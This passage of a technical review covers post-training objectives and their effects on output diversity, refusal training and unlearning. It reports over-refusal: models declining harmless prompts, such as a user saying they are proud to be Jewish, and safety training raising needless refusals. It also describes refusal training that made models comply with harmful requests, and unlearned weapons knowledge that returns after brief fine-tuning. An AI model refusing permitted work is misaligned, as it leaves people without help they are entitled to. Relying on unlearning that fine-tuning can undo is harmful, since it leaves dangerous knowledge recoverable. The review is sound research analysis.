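| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues say that Instruct's diversity collapses during DPO, although the table shows a larger loss at supervised fine-tuning. The order of training explains the difference. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own fine-tuning raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%.

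Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity with one dataset and increased it with another, using the same kind of loss. DPO reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had little diversity left. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO even increased diversity slightly. These results make it hard to attribute most of the collapse to the preference loss, though DPO considerably reduced diversity in a model that was still varied. No lineage used IPO or another bounded-target preference loss, so the study cannot show whether such a loss would have preserved more diversity.

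RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity even though it trained without a KL penalty, so its objective had no finite optimum. This counts against the theory that missing finite targets cause collapse. However, a model that training has barely changed keeps its diversity under any loss, and RL-Zero improved much less than Think. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

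On creative-writing prompts, Think's score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even though its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its diversity of meaning, but its responses still tended to contradict one another, more so than Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of opinions or incoherence.

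Written reasoning did not cause the collapse either. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first lowered accuracy on most tasks but did not restore diversity.

### Fine-tuning for too long

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) provides more evidence that diversity can disappear before any preference training. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two coding models on 5,000 problems for different lengths of time, then gave each checkpoint the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Entropy measures uncertainty about the first token of the response, in nats. Accuracy is the share of single attempts that succeed before reinforcement learning. The last column shows the highest chance, during reinforcement learning, that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

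| Model and epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy | Accuracy | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

Longer fine-tuning made the Qwen model slightly more accurate but much harder to improve with reinforcement learning. GRPO trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same reward. With eight attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance that all succeed or all fail is (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸. This is 19% at p = 18.7%, but 85% at p = 2%, the level to which the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model fell during reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek model's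 entropy also fell by half, but the model still solved enough problems to keep learning. Low entropy was therefore harmful only when accuracy was also low.

Aphale and Liu tried two remedies with finite targets, running each once. A KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the best-of-ten result of the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model from 52.7% to 46.1%. Fine-tuning with label smoothing at α = 0.1 lowered it to 21.4%. They argue that smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary instead of over plausible solutions. But smoothing also tripled the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning, to 60%, which would not be expected from their explanation. The smoothing result therefore needs repeating. The KL result is easier to interpret, because a penalty that keeps a model close to an already narrow reference model cannot restore lost variety.

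### When narrowing is the aim

Developers want post-training to remove some diversity. A base model can be wrong in many ways, and removing its wrong answers makes its output more uniform. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the coding test MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another coding test.

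Majority voting helps less when a model's correct answers are less diverse. Voting over 16 samples raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 for a Think model without written reasoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every model. A model that keeps repeating the same misconception shows both mode collapse and overconfidence.

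In creative writing, quality and diversity conflict. Another language model preferred stories from the Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but these stories were 63% less diverse. This helps a reader who wants one good story, but may not help a thousand readers who each receive nearly the same one.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) describe narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which should make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. They accept that a narrow default can be useful if users can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat by default, as long as it switches when the user turns out to be vegan.

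They tested whether that ability survives training. Each training question described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural divide such as individualism and collectivism. For six such divides, they trained models towards one side. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and reinforcement learning from human feedback on Llama-3.1. After a small part of the first epoch of supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions.

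As training continued, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. This happened with all three methods and on topics absent from the training data. With DPO and reinforcement learning, a weaker KL penalty made this decline worse. The models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view, so most failures did not look like refusals. In Llama-3.1, a little extra training on recognition raised both recognition and the ability to take the requested side from near zero to over 90%, while its default view stayed largely the same.

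DPO's loss cannot be the only cause of the effect, because the effect also appeared under supervised fine-tuning. All three methods used one-sided data, since the labels in the main experiments were unanimous by design. The results with weaker KL penalties suggest that the size of the target also matters. Commercial models train on many values at once, so they may lose less steerability than these models did.

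### Remedies that change the target

A KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards varied output, and it rewards output that the reference model considers likely. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference model

Setting α = β gives the usual penalty. At the optimum, a response's probability is proportional to ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). The table shows how a 60/40 preference changes with a neutral reference model and β = 0.1.

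| α | Resulting split |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as DPO) | 98/2 |
| 0.2 | 88/12 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 |
| 1 | 60/40 |

Raising α works like raising the temperature for whole responses. Ordinary sampling temperature flattens the probability distribution for every next token, even where only one word fits. In one example, a DPO model sampled at temperature 1.4 began a story about a doctor sensibly but then produced fragments of code.

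Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at a higher sampling temperature, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and it beat more careful sampling methods on six. In a separate test on mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard GSM8K problems with 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature.

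Training with a larger α also improved the fine-tuned starting model's calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA, whereas DPO worsened it, and the two methods had similar accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that one change to the preference target can improve both diversity and calibration. However, the answers were single letters, for which whole-response temperature and token temperature have the same effect at the optimum, so a developer might get much of the same calibration gain by rescaling a DPO model's logits.

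The method's version for preference pairs still uses a logistic loss, so, like DPO, it has no finite target. A larger α makes the loss level off at a smaller gap, which probably explains why it helps in a short run.

Other remedies change the reward in reinforcement learning. Gai and colleagues' differential smoothing subtracts γ times the base model's log-probability from the reward of each correct solution, so rarer solutions get a larger reward. At the optimum, the odds between two correct solutions equal their original odds raised to the power 1 − γ/β. Odds of 15 to 1 become 3.9 to 1 if γ is half of β, and 1 to 1 if γ = β. GX-Chen and colleagues also get even odds, by adding just enough reward to each good but rare response.

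Gai and colleagues apply the bonus only to correct solutions because a general reward for entropy also encourages errors. In their tests, a general reward improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but worsened them on MATH500, where problems have few. Differential smoothing improved single-attempt and multiple-attempt accuracy on every dataset they tried, by up to 6.7%. Their theoretical claim about diversity is less clear, because they define a measure on which lower values mean more diversity, then state a theorem in which their method has the higher value.

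Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the answer's current probability, which they estimate from its frequency in a group of samples. If 8 of 16 samples give answer A, one gives answer B, and both answers are correct with a reward of 1, each A sample earns 2 and the B sample earns 16. The training target is then to make each answer's probability proportional to its original reward, so equally good answers end up equally likely. On three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, they measured the share of valid answers that the trained model could produce.

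| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the method depends on detecting when two samples give the same answer. If 16 essays all differ in wording, each counts as a separate answer with the same frequency, and the scaling has no effect. The target can also be too varied. With 5 excellent answers worth 1 each and 100 mediocre ones worth 0.1 each, the target assigns two-thirds of the probability to mediocre answers.

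An earlier proposal, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023), came closer to a fixed finite target. It changed the update so that a given reward moves the model a fixed amount from its starting point. The model did not collapse, but it was unclear whether training would converge, and results beyond the simplest setting were mixed.

A better target may not be enough if finite sampling causes the loss of diversity. Li and colleagues store varied correct solutions from the base model and train on them again whenever their probability falls below its starting value. For a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, this raised the average chance of solving a problem within eight attempts from 45.4% with GRPO to 46.9%, without reducing single-attempt accuracy.

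A developer can also specify the mix of viewpoints directly. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a chosen distribution. At the optimum, each viewpoint's probability is proportional to

(probability under ordinary training)^(1 − w) × (target probability)^w

where w, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training gives 98/2 and the target is 60/40, w = 0.5 gives about 90/10 and w = 0.9 gives 68/32. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities of responses within each viewpoint unchanged, so the model can still prefer well-written arguments to poor ones.

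In practice, Dierking and colleagues match the distribution of views over all relevant prompts together, because estimating it for each prompt would take too many samples. They also consider this pooled target more natural, because they care about the mix of views in deployment across all the prompts that touch on a divide. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this method moved the mix of views on one cultural divide closer to its target, while the model learned to favour one side of another divide. A model could also meet a pooled target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest, so that everyone who asks a particular question gets the same view.

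## Refusal training and unlearning

A developer may want a model to tell varied stories but consistently refuse to help plan an attack. Safety training could therefore justify targets that would be too extreme for matters of taste. Suppose a model receives a million requests that it should refuse. It answers 10,000 of them if it refuses 99%, and one if it refuses 99.9999%. These rates correspond to refusal log-odds of 4.6 and 13.8. Both values are finite, so the need for near-certain refusal supports setting a high target rather than having no target.

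A stronger reason to keep increasing the margin is that the model might then still refuse when inputs are unusual. If an odd phrasing or a rare language lowers the log-odds of refusal by 6, a model that started at 4.6 refuses only 20% of the time, while one that started at 13.8 still refuses 99.96% of the time. Developers can't know how large such drops will be, so they may want more margin than ordinary requests need. But this only helps if extra margin on the training prompts carries over to unfamiliar ones, which none of the experiments below tests directly.

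Increasing the refusal margin on harmful requests may also make a model refuse more harmless requests that look dangerous. If it refuses 1% of these, and further safety training raises their log-odds of refusal by 3, it will refuse 17% of them.

### Needless refusals

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmless and harmful prompts and used other language models to judge the replies. The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

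| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03. Qwen was reliable on these harmful prompts without refusing many harmless ones, while Airavata did badly on both. Many of the needless refusals seem to be reactions to surface features. For example, when a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond, saying its answer might seem discriminatory. The figures for unsafe answers are less certain than those for refusals, because the judges disagreed more about them.

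Safety pressure may still increase needless refusals despite the near-zero correlation. These models differ in their data, size and training, so comparing them cannot show what happens when a developer increases the safety pressure on one model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it compares several reasoning models before and after safety training. One existing method, R2D, taught them to refuse most harmful requests but often made them refuse many more benign ones. Another, SafeChain, reduced refusals of benign requests but gave limited protection. The paper's own method balanced protection and needless refusals better, though it still caused some needless refusals. The comparison supports a link between safety training and needless refusals, but it doesn't show that an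 unbounded loss is responsible, because the methods differ in more than their losses.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Please refuse to answer me!* that models refused harmless requests even when words that would begin a helpful reply were among the likely next tokens. Their method measures how an extreme safety instruction changes the next-token probabilities, then uses that difference to strengthen or weaken refusal depending on the request. On average over five datasets, it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. The method needs no further training, which suggests that these models could already distinguish many harmless requests from malicious ones.

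### Separate targets for clear and borderline requests

A model should refuse a possibly harmful request every time if answering is worse in expectation, even when harm is unlikely. Suppose that answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Refusal is then the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%, so the model should always refuse a request with a 5% chance of being harmful. Uncertainty does, however, affect how much a developer can trust the label. If annotators disagree about whether a request is harmful, a huge target turns one person's judgement into a near-absolute rule, which may then spread to similar requests.

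Developers could therefore set different targets for different kinds of request. The required change depends on where the model starts:

required change = desired log-odds of refusal − current log-odds of refusal

If a model refuses a clearly dangerous request 90% of the time and the developer wants 99.99%, the log-odds of refusal must rise by 7.0. If it refuses a harmless lookalike 30% of the time and the developer wants 1%, they must fall by 3.7. For a borderline request, the developer might choose a small change or none, using the graded preference targets and ties described earlier. None of the studies of needless refusals above tests this scheme.

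A model also has options besides refusing and complying. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes proposals for "safe completions", in which a model is trained to give safe answers instead of following a rigid rule about when to refuse. When asked about a poison, the model might describe symptoms and emergency treatment but not how to prepare it. For borderline requests, this approach may be more useful than any target for the refusal rate.

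### What a bounded gap leaves free

Preference losses such as DPO and IPO act on the log-probability gap between two particular responses, not on the refusal rate, so models with the same gap can behave in opposite ways. Suppose a model should disagree with a harmful statement, and training teaches it to prefer "No" to "Never". The table shows two possible results of widening the gap by exactly 5 nats.

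| Response | Before training | Intended result | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 94.9% | 0.08% |
| Never | 10% | 0.08% | 0.00006% |
| Yes | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |

At τ = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5 nats, so its loss is zero in both cases. The gap can reach this target even if both disagreeing answers become less likely, as long as the log-probability of "Never" falls further.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain when this happens. Let a be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and b the gradient for the rejected response. After a small DPO update, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

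preferred: |a|² − a·b

rejected: a·b − |b|²

The product a·b is large when weight changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely, as often happens with similar texts. If |a|² = 4, |b|² = 9 and a·b = 5, the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1 unit and that of the rejected one falls by 4. If instead |a|² = 9 and |b|² = 4, the preferred response rises by 4 and the rejected one by 1, so a rejected unsafe response becomes more likely even though the gap has widened. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and to fall in Llama-3 8B.

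The same conditions apply to IPO, because its loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. A finite target limits how far that difference moves, but it doesn't determine whether each response's log-probability rises or falls.

### When training to refuse reduces refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 40 percentage points. By step 100, most of the probability had moved to variants of "no" that begin with a space, so the shift towards "Yes" was temporary in this case.

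This happens because each logit combines a hidden vector for the prompt with a vector for the token. Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector along the difference between their two token vectors, and whatever the two words have in common cancels out. In a simplified example with a single scale of agreement, "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden vector towards agreement. When the logit of "No" has fallen by 5, that of "Never" has fallen by 10 and that of "Yes" has risen by 5. These changes produce the last column of the table above.

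For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. They add up the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of each response, giving H for the preferred response and K for the rejected one, and compute

CHES = H·K − |H|²

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. On UltraFeedback, training on high-scoring pairs sharply lowered the probability of preferred responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

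They then tried to make two chat models refuse more often, using about 370 unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses per prompt. They ranked refusals above compliance, and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B, with similar falls on new prompts. For example, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, which it had refused to do before training.

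A wide margin between two refusals does not protect against a harmful answer, because the harmful answer is not in the pair. This is a serious problem for the argument that safety training needs the widest possible margins.

They prevented the fall in refusals by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs per model. The log-probability of the preferred refusals still fell, by 46 nats for Gemma and 28 for Llama, so displacement is not always harmful. Its effect depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Pairs that contrast a human-labelled refusal with a compliant answer did not lower the refusal rate, even without filtering.

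When Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO, the log-probability of the preferred refusals fell by 73 nats for Gemma and 66 for Llama, and the models again refused less often unless the researchers filtered the data. They used a coefficient of 0.01, which by the standard formula gives a distant target of 50 nats. A larger coefficient gives a nearer target, but in the one-word experiments, training with larger coefficients hardly changed the log-probabilities. A nearer target might therefore have limited the damage, but mainly by limiting how much the model learned.

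### Anchoring individual probabilities

Since the gap leaves both probabilities free, developers can control at least one of them by adding ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred response to the DPO loss. In the refusal experiments, this made the preferred refusals more likely and prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the data raised refusals more. The drawback is that cross-entropy on a single response has no finite target. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that at common settings the added term pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as hard as DPO does. In a long run on a small dataset, it drove that response's probability towards 100%.

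Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected response. In the DPO loss, it replaces the trained model's probability of that response with a mixture:

mix(rejected) = λ × new(rejected) + (1 − λ) × ref(rejected)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. Reducing the rejected response's probability to zero therefore adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the gap in the loss. Any further improvement must come from raising the preferred response's probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ times its original probability if the loss falls at every step.

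With a single preference pair, Bounded-DPO's loss is lowest when the preferred response has a probability of 100%, so despite its name, the method does not set a moderate target. Reaching that point would take infinite logits, even though the gap inside the loss is finite there. Bounded-DPO scored higher than DPO on the instruction-following test IFEval, with 27.2 against 25.3 for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 74.3 against 72.7 for one with 7 billion. Cho and colleagues did not test refusals. The guarantee would be weak for them because it protects one exact wording, and a model can refuse in thousands of ways.

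Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, control both responses. Their loss adds three terms:

- an anchor, −0.1 × log-probability of the preferred response
- a floor, which penalises low probabilities for the tokens of the rejected response
- a margin term, max(0, 1.5 − M) × σ(−2.5 × (M − 1)), where M is the difference in average log-probability per token

The margin term is exactly zero once M reaches 1.5, so its target is finite, though it amounts to 300 nats over 200 tokens. The anchor has no finite target. For a token with probability p, the floor is 0.1 × log(1 + exp(−log p − 1.25))^2.5, which is about 0.004 when p is 90% and 2.1 when p is 1%.

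A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 6.15 on MT-bench with SLIME and 5.15 with DPO. Removing the anchor lowered SLIME's score the most, to 5.21. Removing the floor lowered it to 5.74, and removing the cut-off in the margin term lowered it to 5.90. But DPO scored higher than SLIME on Arena-Hard with a Llama model.

Afanasyev and Iov did not test safety either, and the floor could be harmful there. It is meant to protect the grammar and partial reasoning in a rejected answer, but if that answer contains instructions for a weapon, the floor also helps keep those instructions likely. An anchor on refusals seems better suited to safety training than a floor under the content the developer wants to remove.

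### Unlearning without a minimum

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or information about weapons. It is the clearest test of an unbounded objective, because the simplest method reverses ordinary training. Gradient ascent raises the cross-entropy on the unwanted text, which is the same as minimising

gradient-ascent loss = log new(y)

for each unwanted response y. As the probability of y approaches zero, this loss falls towards minus infinity. It has no minimum, and its slope with respect to the log-probability never shrinks.

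Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, keep the rejected half of the DPO loss and drop the preferred half:

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (new(y)/ref(y))^β)

If training has lowered the log-probability of y by d nats, the NPO loss equals (2/β) × log(1 + exp(−βd)), which is logistic loss with d in place of the margin. NPO therefore has no finite target either, but its loss cannot fall below zero, and the size of its gradient with respect to d, 2/(1 + exp(βd)), shrinks towards zero as d grows. The table uses β = 0.1.

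| Fall in log-probability (nats) | Push from gradient ascent | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00009 |

If gradient flow could move the log-probability directly, gradient ascent would lower it by 100 nats at time 100 and by 10,000 nats at time 10,000. NPO would lower it by 29 and 76 nats at the same times. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar contrast for a simple logistic model. Its weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

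They tested both losses on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on all the authors, they tried to make it forget some of them. The goal was to match a model that had never seen those authors. Such a model gives plausible wrong answers but still assigns the true answer some probability. The ideal log-probability of the true answer is therefore finite, and unlearning can push it too low.

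Gradient ascent did overshoot. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the model came closest to the standard at the sixth step and then moved rapidly away. Its general ability collapsed, and its answers turned into gibberish. The best stopping time varied from task to task without a clear pattern. NPO was much more stable. With an added loss that preserved performance on the remaining authors, it was the only method that could forget 10% of the authors while keeping most of the model's usefulness. After tuning the weight of that loss, Zhang and colleagues could make the model forget 90%.

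NPO's optimum would still be at infinity, so its advantage comes from slowing down near a useful result. Some of the benefit also comes from the added loss, since gradient ascent collapses less badly with similar additions. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports average scores on MUSE-News, another unlearning benchmark, of 0.56 to 0.59 for gradient ascent, 0.63 to 0.64 for NPO and up to 0.70 for newer methods.

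Training a model to answer "I don't know" avoids pushing a probability down without limit, but it can cause needless refusals. In the TOFU tests, models trained this way or with DPO tended to claim ignorance on common-sense questions too.

### Steering activations to a fixed target

Another family of methods changes the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, together with an unlearning method called CUT. It computes a direction v by subtracting the model's activations for "You are an expert at" a dangerous subject from those for "You are a novice at" it. On dangerous text, training minimises

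|new activations − (old activations + c × v)|²

where c sets how far to move. On ordinary text, it minimises |new activations − old activations|². Both are squared losses with finite targets, so training stops pushing when the activations arrive. RMU, a later version of the method, steers the activations on dangerous text towards a fixed random vector.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, where random guessing would score 25% on every multiple-choice test. LLMU is a method built on gradient ascent.

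| Method | Biology | Cyber | MMLU | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |

CUT removed far more of the dangerous knowledge and did far less damage. This strongly supports using a finite target in unlearning, although the methods also differ in where they act. Even with a finite target, the removal was imprecise. CUT greatly lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, including introductory material that a developer would want to keep.

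Developers can also redirect a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that this lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

### How lasting the removal is

A model can meet its unlearning target and still contain the knowledge it was trained to forget. *The WMDP Benchmark* tested for this by training simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations of a model unlearned with CUT, and the classifiers did little better than chance. But *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) later found that 200 steps of fine-tuning could restore nearly all of the accuracy on the biology questions, both for RMU and for two other unlearning methods.

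*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a model unlearned with RMU to one that never learned the unwanted subject because its developers had filtered it out of the pretraining data. The RMU model regained its original performance on the subject within 50 training steps, whereas the filtered model needed 350. Most of what RMU had suppressed must therefore have remained in the weights.

The unbounded losses are no more durable, and pushing a probability further down evidently does not erase what produced it. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers all recovered the knowledge quickly. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that even later training on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics, weakened unlearning, though less than training on related text did.

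Unlearning lasts longer with some newer methods. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that JensUn kept accuracy on forgotten questions at 3% after further training, on both unrelated and related data. In a harder test, accuracy on forgotten topics was 5% after 200 steps of relearning and 15% after 1,000. JensUn was this durable only with a longer unlearning run of 400 steps, so stopping as soon as a model appears to have forgotten may be too early. Developers who keep control of a model's weights can instead, with less computation, reapply the unlearning update after each round of fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that this lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even in models that had relearned the material directly.
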